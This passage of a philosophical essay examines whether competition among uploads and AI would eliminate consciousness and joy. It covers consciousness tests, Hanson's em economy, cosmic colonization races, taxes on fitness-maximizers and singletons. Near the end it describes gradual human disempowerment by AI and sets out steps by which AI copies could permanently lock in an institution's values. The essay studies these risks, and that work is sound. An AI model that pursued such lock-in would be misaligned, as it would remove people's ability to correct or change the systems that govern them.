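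The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for a few rare targets. The researchers recorded brain activity in 120 of them with functional MRI, in 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, and in 34 with electrodes inside the skull. IIT's supporters favor the back of the cortex as the place where consciousness arises, while workspace theorists emphasize the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

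| What the researchers examined | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about the image | Best at the back, with nothing to gain from adding prefrontal activity | In prefrontal cortex too | Both regions distinguished faces from objects, but prefrontal cortex mostly lacked information about which way they faced |
| How activity changes over time | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | Prefrontal cortex "ignites" briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears | Activity at the back tracked the duration, and there was generally no ignition when the image disappeared |
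| Which regions synchronize | Regions at the back, throughout the experience | Prefrontal cortex and regions specialized for the kind of image | No lasting synchrony at the back, but some between frontal and early visual areas |

Both theories got some things right and something important wrong. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that workspace theorists can't easily blame the missing ignition on insensitive equipment, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the image appeared. But Ferrante and colleagues declared no winner, and they note that either side could revise its claim about where in the brain consciousness arises and keep the core of its theory. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same theories in monkeys and mice.

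Even a clear victory wouldn't have settled much about posthumans. Every participant was a living human, with a human brain's organization, physical wiring and metabolism together. Experiments on such people can show which of their brain processes accompany experience, but not which would still accompany it in a machine that had the same organization but no metabolism.

### Checking a mind against a list

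The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long and their co-authors proposed a way to assess machines for consciousness without first choosing a theory of it. They assume for the sake of argument that the right computations are enough for consciousness, then work out what a machine would need to be conscious under each of several scientific theories. Their 2023 report derived fourteen indicators this way. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) names five sources for the list, including global workspace theory and higher-order theories. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in that state. One indicator is a workspace with limited capacity, so that information has to compete to enter it. Another is that information in the workspace becomes available to every other part of the system.

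The 2023 report found no strong candidate for consciousness among AI systems at the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. That finding is now old, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the report's list of indicators didn't allow for systems that act as agents. The team published a newer version of its method in 2025. In that version, according to *AI and Consciousness* (2026), the indicators are evidence for or against consciousness, provided the assumption about computation is true.

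That proviso matters a great deal for an upload. If human brains have the indicators, a faithful upload has them too, so checking an upload against the list only restates the assumption we started with. The list is more useful for posthumans who have rebuilt themselves. Suppose one of them outsources its arithmetic to one firm and its conversation to another, and each firm sees only its own job. Nothing is then broadcast to the whole system, and a workspace theorist would have a definite reason to worry that the posthuman isn't conscious.

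Researchers have also begun to look for such structures inside language models. Chandaria and colleagues discuss case studies of this kind as evidence that consciousness and intelligence call for similar designs. Finding something like a workspace in a model would show something about how the model handles information, but it would suggest felt experience only to someone who already thought that handling information this way was enough for it.

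### Why nobody might notice

A gradual loss of consciousness might leave every ordinary sign of consciousness in place, which would make it harder to notice than most catastrophes, such as a plague that killed half of humanity.

A civilization of uploads might ask its members every year whether they enjoy music. In the first year, they say yes because they do. Over the next century, they replace their faculties one by one with rented modules, including the module that answers surveys, which was trained on how music lovers talked about music. In the hundredth year, they still say yes, but nobody feels anything. Historians relying on the surveys would wrongly conclude that the enjoyment had lasted the whole century.

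We can use Bayes' theorem to put the difficulty more exactly. When someone reports a feeling, the odds that they are conscious change as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{report if conscious})}{P(\text{report if not conscious})}$$

Reports of feelings are evidence of consciousness if conscious things are more likely to give them than unconscious things are. In ordinary life they are much more likely, because things that feel nothing, such as chairs, don't tell us about their feelings. But if an unconscious upload would give exactly the same reports as a conscious one, even a billion reports would not change the odds that an upload is conscious.

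The uploads might not notice the change from the inside. Seth remarks that a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change. Chalmers would expect a rational being to notice, and he points out that when consciousness fades in everyday life, our abilities fade with it, as when a person falling asleep stops following a conversation. This gives the uploads some hope, since a member who was losing the experience of color might start to confuse red and orange. But they would probably treat the confusion as a fault and add a module to tell the colors apart, which would correct the errors without restoring the experience.

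Outsiders might also be unable to tell whether posthuman minds were conscious. Hutter argues that a very advanced society of virtual minds would compress its information to save memory, and that perfectly compressed information looks just like random noise. Biological humans might not recognize that the members of such a society were communicating, let alone be able to judge whether they were happy.

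The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed two tests that don't take a machine's reports about its own consciousness at face value. She developed one of them, the AI Consciousness Test, with the astrophysicist Edwin Turner. The examiner asks the machine increasingly difficult questions about ideas that come easily to beings with an inner life, such as whether it could survive the destruction of its hardware or whether two minds could swap bodies. At the hardest level, the machine has to come up with such ideas on its own. It must not have learned about consciousness from humans before the test, because it could then repeat what they say.

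This condition is sensible, and it makes the fraction in the formula larger than 1. But an upload remembers being human and grew up with stories about ghosts, so it could pass the test whether or not it felt anything. The same is true of language models trained on human writing. The test is better suited to a machine raised in isolation. Even then, a cat would fail the test, so failing it is little evidence that a machine isn't conscious.

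Schneider's other proposal is the chip test. Surgeons temporarily replace a part of your brain that supports consciousness with a chip, and you say whether anything is missing from your experience. If part of your visual field disappears, the chip may be made of a material that can't support consciousness. Chalmers considered a similar experiment in 1995 and thought it pointless because everyone already knows how it would turn out. If the chip does exactly what the neurons did, you will report that nothing has changed, even if something has. If it doesn't, you may report a loss, but the cause could be the chip's design rather than the silicon. The chip test could therefore reveal that a particular product is defective, which would be worth knowing before uploading, but it couldn't reassure someone who worried that even a perfect functional copy might not be conscious.

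### Value in a world that feels nothing

Perhaps we don't need to know whether posthumans would be conscious, if their lives could be valuable even without consciousness. Bostrom says only that "most of us" would value alien minds provided they could have conscious experience, and some philosophers have disagreed.

In 1903 G. E. Moore argued against Sidgwick's view that beauty has no value apart from someone's awareness of it. He asked readers to compare two worlds that no one will ever see, one as beautiful as they can imagine and the other a heap of filth. Moore thought it would be better for the beautiful one to exist. If he was right, a society with splendid buildings and elegant proofs but no conscious members would contain at least some value. But by 1912 he thought that nothing could be good in itself without some feeling. Even on his earlier view, competing firms would have no particular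 reason to make their world beautiful.

Bostrom faces a bigger challenge from views on which satisfying preferences is valuable in itself, even if no one feels anything. An outsourced posthuman has goals, since its executive module scans and manages them, and it often achieves those goals. On such a view, the society may be full of beings whose lives are going well.

Bostrom's comparison with corporations suggests a reply to the view that preferences matter even without experience. A corporation also pursues goals, but hardly anyone thinks that missing a sales target is bad for the corporation itself. Defenders of the view must either accept that it is or explain why a posthuman's goals count when a corporation's don't. They might say that only a single agent with its own beliefs and plans has real preferences, but this seems to exclude many of the outsourcers, whose beliefs and plans are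 spread across a dozen suppliers.

Illusionists can't say that value depends on phenomenal consciousness unless they are willing to say that nothing has ever had value. They have to explain why pain is bad and joy is good by what these states do. They can still fear something very like Bostrom's first scenario, in which posthumans lose whatever processes make up our joy and love while the economy keeps growing. For an illusionist, though, inspecting how the posthumans work could settle whether this had happened, because there would be no further fact about their experience to discover.

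None of these views implies that the uninhabited society would be good. Any view that counts satisfied preferences in its favor would also have to count frustrated ones against it, and most agents in a crowded market might want far more than they could ever get.

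## Whether competition would select against consciousness and joy

Even if an uninhabited society is possible and would be worthless, it may still be very unlikely. Competition would produce one only if consciousness were a handicap, making agents who have it multiply more slowly than agents who don't, and would produce Bostrom's world of drudgery only if enjoyment were a handicap. Bostrom never claimed to know that consciousness or enjoyment is a handicap, and most of the evidence comes from economic models of situations that nobody has observed.

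### What consciousness might cost

Whether a firm could save money by building minds without consciousness depends on what consciousness does. Global workspace theory identifies consciousness with the broadcasting of information across the brain, which presumably helps when no single system in the brain can handle a problem alone. If the theory is right, a firm that needed minds with this ability couldn't leave out consciousness, because the broadcasting and the consciousness would be the same thing.

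Some philosophers think consciousness has no effects and merely accompanies the brain processes that produce behavior, as noise accompanies an engine. In that case, selection couldn't act on consciousness directly. It could still eliminate consciousness by favoring processes that happen to lack it, just as a carmaker who switches to electric motors because they are cheaper to run also gets quieter cars.

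Bostrom's worry is most serious if consciousness serves a useful function in brains but other systems could perform that function with fewer resources. Consciousness could then have helped animals survive without being favored in those systems, just as legs work well for animals but cars use wheels.

### Whether efficient work would be pleasant

Bostrom discusses whether enjoyment makes work less efficient in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2014), a section of *Superintelligence*. In the worldwide surveys he cites, people rate their happiness at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, and report good moods more often than bad ones. An optimist might infer that moderate happiness helps a mind function.

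Bostrom thinks this is weak evidence, because a mood that suited hunter-gatherers on the savanna need not suit an upload. An upload's mood would also be easy to adjust with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. In the unregulated economy he is considering, investors in uploaded workers would choose whichever mood was most profitable.

Humans may be more cheerful than their work requires. Bostrom suggests that cheerfulness could have evolved as a signal, since a cheerful person seems healthy, popular and confident of more good luck. An employer who could inspect a worker's mind would not need the signal. Perhaps joyful workers would also waste time daydreaming, while sullen or anxious ones kept working and made fewer mistakes. Bostrom imagines someone running on a steep treadmill with no break until she dies in 49 years. But he thinks the most productive mood could just as well be "joyful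 eagerness", in which case the same economy could be close to a paradise.

Even a small difference in productivity might determine whether owners make their workers happy or anxious. If anxious workers earn 1 percent more than happy ones, an owner who cares only about profit has a reason to make every worker anxious, and the reverse holds if happy workers earn more. Evidence that happiness is *roughly* neutral for productivity therefore wouldn't be reassuring. Different jobs would probably favor different moods, though, so a mixture seems more likely than every worker being miserable or every worker being happy.

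Pleasure and pain could also disappear together. Bostrom points out that an artificial agent without an animal past might work better from an explicit description of its goals than from felt rewards. He thinks the loss of consciousness is most plausible for AI designed from scratch, but that uploads could also lose it through successive modifications.

### Hanson's economy of uploads

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes in detail what competition might do to uploads, which he calls ems. He assumes that emulations of human brains are the first cheap form of human-level AI. His prediction about wages, as quoted by Econlib, also assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs and that ems have not organized to avoid competing with one another.

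Suppose a job pays ten dollars an hour and the hardware for one em costs two. An em can make a copy that offers to do the job for nine, another em can offer a copy for eight, and so on until the wage is barely above two. Being unusually clever doesn't help for long, because clever ems can make copies too. Hanson concludes that ems work most of the time because their wages are close to subsistence. Most are temporary copies that do one short task and then end.

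In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson adds that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans and would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, an em would live through a year in about nine hours. Many of the short-lived copies would last only a few hours.

How grim this is depends on how far wages would exceed subsistence, which the book apparently leaves vague. A review of it, also called *The Age of Em* (2016), asks whether they would be 50 percent above subsistence or only 1 percent. Suppose an em can work for sixteen hours a day, measured in its own time. If a full day's work earns 1 percent more than the em needs to stay alive, it can take about ten minutes of leisure. If it earns 50 percent more, the em can take more than five hours, which is about as much as many people have now.

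Nothing in this model makes ems unconscious. Hanson predicts their behavior largely by analogy with ours, so he has to assume that they still have roughly human minds. His critics doubt that ems would keep such minds for long. One objection is that investors who copy only a tiny sample of humans would presumably pick the most "robot-like" ones (Econlib, 2016). Scott Alexander, in a passage that Hanson quotes in *Alexander on Age of Em*, goes further and expects investors to lobotomize and drug ems until they are cogs that would "no more fall in love than an automobile would eat hay". He isn't sure what it would mean for such beings to be conscious.

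Hanson replies that Alexander values leisure so highly that he can't see people absorbed in their work as human. Hanson finds this ironic because Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist, is one of the most human and productive workers Hanson knows. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks hard work makes a life worthless. But Alexander predicts that investors would remove whatever makes absorption in work a conscious experience, and Hanson's reply doesn't show that they wouldn't. Both predictions could be right at different times, since ems might resemble us while brains are hard to edit and stop resembling us once editing is easy.

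### Sotala on the limits that kept us human

The Finnish writer Kaj Sotala thinks easy editing is one case of a general danger. In *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), he argues that many human traits have lasted because our bodies, minds and surroundings left us few alternatives, and that technology removes these limits one by one.

Sotala's main example is a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Spiegelman put RNA from a virus in a dish with the materials it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a new dish and repeated the process. In nature the virus needed genes for things like its protein coat, but in the dish those genes only slowed copying. After 74 generations, the strands had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220.

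People have always told stories, enjoyed company and had minds of their own. Sotala thinks we could lose these things once we can merge our minds, rewrite our desires, hand our thinking over to unconscious programs and copy the best workers. Anyone who chose not to make these changes would have to compete with others who did.

Spiegelman's experiment is good evidence that selection removes traits that have become useless, but not that love or consciousness would become useless. The RNA could lose nearly everything because it had so little to do in the dish. Posthumans would have customers, rivals and possibly enemies, and dealing with them might take a rich mind. New technology could also help people keep a trait they valued, for instance by letting a storyteller pass on her love of stories to every copy of herself. One of Sotala's readers replied that humans have so far developed in the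 opposite direction from the RNA. This is true, but the limits Sotala has in mind are still mostly in place.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, describes how competition among institutions could lead to such a loss of value. Firms pay people because they need workers, and make what people want because people have money to spend. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The paper argues that these needs help keep institutions serving human interests, and that AI could gradually remove them by doing the same jobs better. This could happen without any machine seizing power, because a firm or government that insisted on relying on people would fall behind its rivals. Those that gained money from AI could also use that money to influence laws and culture in their favor.

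The paper is about human influence, and a future without it might still be full of happy machines. But the paper weakens a hopeful reply to Bostrom, that the economy will always supply some joy because conscious customers will pay for it. If humans no longer have money or votes that matter, and the agents who replace them as customers don't care about joy, no one will pay for it.

Hanson expects biological humans to do much better than this. In his book they retire and live comfortably on what they own, and according to Econlib, ems would dominate them no more than ordinary workers dominate shareholders. Retired shareholders today collect dividends without working, but they live under governments that still need most of their fellow citizens. Their experience is therefore weak evidence of how owners would fare in a country where no citizen is needed.

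### Hanson's race to the stars

An economy on one planet might eventually run out of room to grow, and Bostrom's fear of losing the unclaimed parts of the universe rests on an older model of Hanson's. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, considers a wave of colonists spreading through space. They land at an "oasis", such as a star, use its resources to grow, then launch new "seeds" toward other oases. He assumes that

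- nothing travels faster than light;
- no one can enforce property rights in an oasis before somebody lands there;
- colonists' values vary or can change, and no one stops colonies from acting on them;
- the race lasts long enough for the fastest strategies to take over the frontier.

Let $N$ be the number of seeds that a colony launches, and let $A$ be the number that have to set out for one to survive the flight. On average, then, the number of its seeds that survive is

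$$G = \frac{N}{A}$$

Suppose $G$, the number of seeds from each oasis that survive to found a new colony, is 2 for the colonists at the very front. Some of them could leave a little earlier or aim a little farther, lose more seeds on the way, and still replace themselves. They would then move ahead of the rest and become the new front. This can continue until $G$ falls to 1, so at a stable frontier only one seed from each oasis founds a new colony, even if the oasis launched a trillion.

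Hanson also concludes that such colonists, in a steadily moving wave, would have infinite patience for any investment whose returns kept up with the wave, but would place less value on anything that fell behind it. Colonists who fell behind would hurry to catch up instead of building a lasting civilization. He compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves charcoal behind.

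The model includes only speed, distance, cost and survival, not joy or consciousness. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson's later plain-language account of the model, says frontier colonists would spend little on luxuries but could still find "value, nobility, and happiness in their lives". The model is therefore evidence against leisure at the frontier, but not evidence that anyone there would be miserable or unconscious. Hanson gives at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years, which is modest support for a prediction about the fate of everything we value.

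### Racing now and enjoying later

The AI researcher Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author on the ethics of digital minds, have questioned whether people who want a joyful future would lose such a race. An agent that cares about the distant future has the same reason to grow as one that maximizes fitness, because more resources now will allow more joy later. It can therefore compete just as hard and postpone joy until the race is over.

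We can write the growth rate of such an agent as

$$g_e = (1 - c)g$$

where $g$ is the growth rate open to everyone and $c$ is the share of output that the agent spends on valued activity now. An agent that spends a tenth of its output on music grows at nine tenths of the full rate. If it postpones all its music, $c$ is zero and $g_e = g$. Selection then can't tell the music lover from the fitness-maximizer, because they behave in the same way.

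The formula also shows how far behind an agent would fall by spending a little on enjoyment early. If a rival that spends nothing on enjoyment multiplies its resources by $F$ during the race, an agent that started with the same amount ends up with $F^{-c}$ times the rival's resources. The table assumes that $F$ is a trillion.

| Share of output spent on enjoyment during the race | Final resources compared with a rival who spent nothing |
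|---|---|
| 50% | One millionth |
| 10% | 6% |
| 1% | 76% |
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 0% | 100% |

An agent could therefore devote one percent of its output to music throughout the race and still end up with about three quarters of what it would otherwise have had. If the race ends, the total loss is bounded, unlike in the earlier example of a population whose eudaemonic share shrinks forever.

The table understates the disadvantage of slow colonists in a race where the first to arrive takes the whole star. Speed matters more than growth in such a race, and a probe 1 percent slower than its rivals would be 100 million light-years behind after they had traveled 10 billion. But Shulman argues that a probe could carry just an instruction to build concert halls at the end, which would take up a tiny part of its memory and might slow it by a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, it would be a hundredth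 of a light-year behind, which would matter far less than chance collisions and uneven distances between stars.

Shulman also thinks the race to claim stars has to end, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. As fewer unclaimed stars remain, there is less reason to use up resources to expand slightly faster, and an agent that wants joy can start using its resources to create it.

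Hanson's later account supports this objection more than his image of a wildfire suggests. He writes that competition at the frontier would select only weakly against leaving a few colonists behind to settle down. Their descendants could fill the abandoned oases, and he assumes that defending a developed oasis takes far fewer resources than conquering one. Most of the colonized universe would eventually lie far behind the frontier, so its character would depend largely on what these settlers wanted. But Hanson thinks their wants could be somewhat arbitrary, and they need not include joy.

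Christiano expects natural selection to favor patience, because agents who care about the world a thousand years from now will do more to shape it than agents who don't. *Should we expect the future to be good* reconstructs his argument as assuming that each generation creates the next and gives it values. People have never had much control over their successors' values, since children and new employees arrive with ideas of their own, but minds that could copy themselves exactly would have far more control. MacAskill similarly argues in *Better Futures* that advanced technology could allow values to persist for a very long time, partly because digital minds needn't die.

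However, patient agents can have terrible values. A patient tyrant and a patient lover of music can both wait a billion years, and if they grow at the same rate, selection will preserve their initial proportions. *Should we expect the future to be good* expresses doubt that people with our values would have disproportionate influence over the future, or that they would make it good even if they did. Hanson is also skeptical that altruists will win by being patient. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, he writes that successful strategies do sometimes include altruism, but usually as a way to gain prestige or strike mutually beneficial deals.

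### Where postponement fails

The music lover's plan has to survive until the end of the race, and nothing about the race helps it survive. When $c$ is zero, selection favors neither the agents who keep the wish for music nor those who lose it. Suppose one agent in a thousand loses the wish in each generation and no one regains it. After 1,000 generations, 37 percent still have it. After 10,000 generations, only about one in 22,000 do.

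Copying errors need not cause such a loss. If one copy in a billion failed, only about one agent in 100,000 would be lost over 10,000 generations, and Bostrom thinks error-correcting codes could make such errors negligible. But growth and learning could still change what an agent wants, which is why he proposed safety pacts. If that happened, the music lovers would have to gain about as many converts as they lost to keep their numbers steady. A simple probe with fixed instructions might avoid this danger, but one clever enough to handle surprises for ten billion years might also be able to reconsider its instructions.

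Postponing enjoyment also works only if it eventually becomes safe to stop competing. If conquering a star takes few resources, agents who start to enjoy themselves will be easy targets, so everyone has to keep arming and $c$ has to stay near zero permanently. Hanson's assumption that defense takes few resources therefore matters a great deal, but he admits that long-distance weapons might be able to destroy an oasis even if no one could profitably capture it.

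The uploads in *The Age of Em* are in a worse position than the colonists. They spend nearly all their wages on staying alive, so most of them can't save for a retirement in which they could enjoy music. A copy that exists for three hours can't postpone its pleasures. The owners of the hardware could grow rich now and enjoy the results later, but this helps the workers only if the owners care about them.

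Waiting would also destroy some goods. Two friends who put off their friendship for a billion years may have nothing left to resume, and parents can't postpone their daughter's childhood until they are free to enjoy it. A totalist might accept these losses, since later friendships and childhoods could more than make up for them, but they are harder to accept for someone who cares about particular people and traditions.

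If unconscious machines competed and built conscious beings at the end, the universe could still contain plenty of joy, but none of those who began the competition would be there to feel it. If the competitors stayed conscious, they could postpone pleasure until the end but might still suffer along the way.

### What we could observe now

Some of these claims have consequences we could look for today, though none would settle the matter. Suppose experiments found that cheerful people do better work in most jobs. This would be only slight evidence that uploads in a competitive economy would be joyful, because an upload's mood would depend on edits that no one has tried. If we started with even odds that joy will make uploads more competitive, and thought the finding 1.2 times as likely if it will as if it won't, our confidence should rise only from 50 percent to about 55.

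Language models already write and program for paying customers. If we learned that they feel nothing, it would support the claim that much skilled work doesn't require consciousness and that many buyers don't insist on it, though it wouldn't show that every kind of work could be done without it. We can't yet draw even this limited conclusion, because the estimates Chandaria and colleagues obtained were too far apart to tell us whether these models feel anything.

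Human attempts to preserve a purpose also provide some evidence. A charity that still served its founder's aims after 500 years would slightly support postponement, while heirs who gambled away a miser's savings would count slightly against it. But Christiano would expect human organizations to drift, because they have to hire from a population that doesn't share the founder's values. Their failures are therefore little evidence about minds that could copy themselves.

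Evidence of a race to colonize space might be visible from Earth. Hanson predicts that if a wave of alien colonists has already passed us, we should find a wall of activity far away and a shortage of the resources that support rapid growth nearby. Finding both would be strong evidence that such races happen, but no evidence of whether anyone enjoyed them. So far astronomers can explain what they see without any colonists. We would expect this if no one has started a race near us, or if the colonists passed long ago and left the slow-burning stars alone.

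## Whether the loss could be prevented, and at what price

If competition does favor joyless or mindless agents, intelligent beings might still change what selection favors rather than be eliminated for resisting it. Bostrom argues that no principle of evolution prevents this, and dog breeders have been doing something similar for thousands of years. He thinks only two methods could work even in principle: stopping fitness-maximizers from ever arising, or arranging society so that eudaemonic agents are the fittest.

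### Why keeping out the dangerous variants fails

Random copying errors are relatively easy to prevent. Engineers could check several times that an upload's copy matches the original before running it, and they could encrypt a self-copying machine's instructions so that almost any random change would stop the machine from working.

The surprises that come with growth and learning are much harder to prevent. Two modules that are harmless separately might behave unexpectedly when connected, and a new ideology might turn a contented music lover into someone who wants only to multiply. A society could rule this out only by banning enhancement, personal experiments and any changes to how it is organized. Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in its own right.

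Even this wouldn't be enough, because some people alive today would gladly give up their leisure to make more copies of themselves, and they would still multiply. They would have to disappear from the population, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to make that happen. He therefore keeps prevention as a supplement for specific dangers. For example, he thinks we might outlaw powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

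### Taxes and subsidies

Whether a trait is fit depends on the environment, which for social creatures includes laws and customs. Skill at picking locks, for example, is more useful in a town without police. Bostrom therefore thinks it would be misleading to accuse people who protect eudaemonic agents of supporting the weak, since a society's rules help determine who is weak.

He would not ban outsourcing, because it is the most efficient way to do many jobs. He suggests taxing it and subsidizing eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continues only where it brings the greatest returns. Many agents without an inner life could stay, just as other species live alongside us and are often useful. Only those that shrink the space available to eudaemonic agents are a threat.

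The tax might not have to be high. Suppose eudaemonic agents and fitness-maximizers each own 100 units of resources. As in the earlier example, the eudaemonic agents' resources grow by 1 percent per period and the fitness-maximizers' by just over 3 percent. After one period, the eudaemonic agents own 101 units and the fitness-maximizers own 103.02. If the government moves 1.01 units from the fitness-maximizers to the eudaemonic agents, each group has 102.01. A tax of just under 1 percent of the fitness-maximizers' resources per period would keep the eudaemonic share at half for as long as those growth rates lasted.

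But the tax office would have to know which agents are eudaemonic, and an unconscious upload might give the same answers as a conscious one. If passing the office's test were enough to collect the subsidy, selection would favor agents that pass it using the fewest resources, whether or not they feel anything. The policy would work better against drudgery, since an inspector can see whether an agent plays chess in the afternoon, but the agent might play joylessly for the money. Bostrom's remedy therefore depends on a better theory of consciousness than anyone has now.

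### Why a free market might not be enough

Bostrom considers the objection that eudaemonic agents could look after themselves, just as people now buy music and take vacations without a government taxing investment to persuade them. He gives three reasons for doubting this.

Property may not be secure. Powerful non-eudaemonic agents could rob eudaemonic ones in a coup, or more subtly by influencing governments to pass unfair laws. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to come out ahead. Even perfect policing would not protect the stars that nobody owns yet.

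Preferences may also change. A market will supply music only while enough of its customers love it. For enough of them to keep loving it, music lovers would have to live indefinitely without losing that love, pass it on just as strong to nearly all their offspring, or win about one convert for each music lover lost.

The last is the free-rider problem. Suppose ten uploads have ten units of money each, and all want conscious music lovers to exist a million years from now. They can pay into a fund to protect such beings. Each unit in the fund is worth 0.3 units to each upload, or 3 units in total.

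| How many uploads pay ten units | Net gain to each one that pays | Net gain to each one that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 | – |
| Nine | 17 | 27 |
| One | −7 | 3 |
| None | – | 0 |

Each upload does better by 7 units if it keeps its money, whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way, the fund stays empty and each misses a gain of 20 units. They could all sensibly vote for a compulsory tax of 10 units each. In a population of millions, the temptation not to pay would be even stronger, because one person's payment would make almost no difference to the outcome.

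This argument applies to people who care whether *anyone* enjoys music in the distant future, but someone who wants to hear music herself will buy a ticket. Fitness-maximizers would also vote against the tax, so its supporters would have to pass it while they still had enough votes.

### Why one country could not do it alone

Suppose one country adopts the tax in the example above, while its neighbor contains only fitness-maximizers and has no tax. The first country's wealth grows by about 2 percent per period and the neighbor's by about 3 percent. If they start out equally rich, the neighbor is twice as rich after about 70 periods and nearly a thousand times as rich after 700. If a period is a day, the nearly thousandfold gap opens in less than two years.

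Bostrom argues that selection has only moved from agents to countries. A country that protects its music lovers will eventually lose its influence, its independence or its policy. If it foresaw this, it might drop the policy early, much as an upload might delete its love of music before competition required it.

He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, since a singleton has no outside competitors. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), it must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its territory, including taxation. A world government on Earth wouldn't qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

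A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise went almost unnoticed. It could even be a moral code that required its followers to favor one another, because once enough people followed it, the rest would have a selfish reason to join them. Bostrom also thinks a singleton could spread through space without breaking up, if it gave its colonists a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. It could put off colonization until it knew how to do this reliably.

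This range of possible singletons makes Bostrom's conclusion easier to accept, but also less informative. If a shared moral code counts as a singleton, then "only a singleton could control evolution" means little more than that the policy has to bind everyone who could make it fail. Many people who would be horrified by a world government could agree with that.

Even so, the conclusion could be false. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) mentions the possibility that defense will become so much easier than attack that several powers can keep a balance forever. A country a thousand times poorer than its neighbor could then go on subsidizing music undisturbed, although it would probably lose the race to settle space. The gap in wealth would also be smaller if its citizens could postpone most of their enjoyment, as Christiano and Shulman suggest.

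### How a remedy could make a mistake permanent

Bostrom warns that if a singleton went wrong, the whole civilization would go wrong, because nothing outside the singleton would correct it. By contrast, when a state adopts a ruinous economic system today, some of its people emigrate, other states overtake it, and reformers can point to places that are doing better.

Preventing a whimper could bring about another of the existential disasters in Bostrom's 2002 classification. A world government that halted technology forever would cause a crunch, and an intolerant one that allowed posthumans only a small part of the good things open to them would cause a shriek.

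Suppose that civilization has a 30 percent chance of ending in a whimper without a singleton, and that a singleton would prevent this but has a 40 percent chance of going permanently bad. If the two disasters are equally terrible, we should do without the singleton. Swapping the figures would reverse the conclusion. Nobody knows the real figures, and Bostrom says we have no strong reason to think that the default course is bad. So although he argues at length in the 2004 paper that only a singleton would work, he ends it by treating what we should promote now as a separate question.

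Some critics think this is a bad trade. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that a strong global government would probably increase existential risk overall. It criticizes a later proposal by Bostrom about technologies that could devastate civilization, but a government set up to protect joy could go wrong in the same ways.

### How permanent the mistake could be

No government has lasted long enough to give us much evidence about permanence. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) ask why none has lasted longer, and whether the reasons will still apply after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They say that global value lock-in happens when the range of values that powerful agents might ever adopt becomes much smaller.

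Past regimes fell to foreign armies, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after twelve years. Their leaders died and left power to people with other ideas. New technology changed what people believed, and soldiers sometimes joined the rebels. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and AGI could replace mortal leaders and disloyal soldiers.

An institution that wanted to keep its founders' values could proceed roughly as follows.

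1. It stores the values in a digital mind, which could be an emulation of a founder, and keeps copies in many places.
2. It gives the work of government and defense to AI systems that share those values.
3. When a new dilemma comes up, it starts a fresh copy of the original mind, which has had no time to drift, and asks for a ruling.
4. If it worries about chance errors, it asks many copies with slightly different backgrounds and follows the majority.

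MacAskill compares the third step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what the United States Constitution means, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution with uncontested power could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. They are less sure about trillions, but think it more likely than not that this is possible if no aliens interfere. They don't predict that anyone will build such an institution. They consider their argument weakest where it assumes that an AI could learn about the world without its values ever shifting. They answer that a sufficiently conservative institution could block any line of thought that might change its values, even if philosophy stopped as a result. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky also names lock-in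 as one of the weakest points in his case for the importance of this century.

Lock-in wouldn't require a police state. Forethought's essay points out that a dictator who could design his citizens could make them love the regime, so he would have no need to watch them. Free people might also lock in their views. A zealot could edit his own mind so that no evidence would shake his faith, and parents could choose their children's opinions. If this technology had existed in 1300, people might still regard lending at interest as a sin. If moral progress depends partly on young people who disagree with their elders, it might stop at whatever point we had reached when the technology arrived.

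MacAskill expects that the variance in how good the future could be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. This figure is his own judgment, and it suggests he takes lock-in very seriously.

Preventing an evolutionary whimper would require some of the same technology as lock-in. Bostrom distrusts the market partly because preferences can change, but lock-in is dangerous too, since it might stop them from ever changing again. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes a compromise in which an institution could be changed only through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It might protect consciousness and free debate forever and leave everything else open.

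Protecting a short list of values seems better than fixing a whole way of life, but even a short list can contain a mistake. Suppose the founders accept integrated information theory and permanently forbid uploads on ordinary computers. If functionalism is true, they have ruled out an enormous number of happy lives without any benefit. If they instead accept functionalism and integrated information theory is true, they may spend their subsidies on a society with no conscious members.

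### Other remedies and the cooperation they need

The alternatives to a deliberately created singleton also depend on cooperation, though not always from the same people or for the same length of time.

| Remedy | Who has to cooperate | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | Everyone within reach | Permanently |
| Coalition formed during a conflict | The members of the winning side | Permanently |
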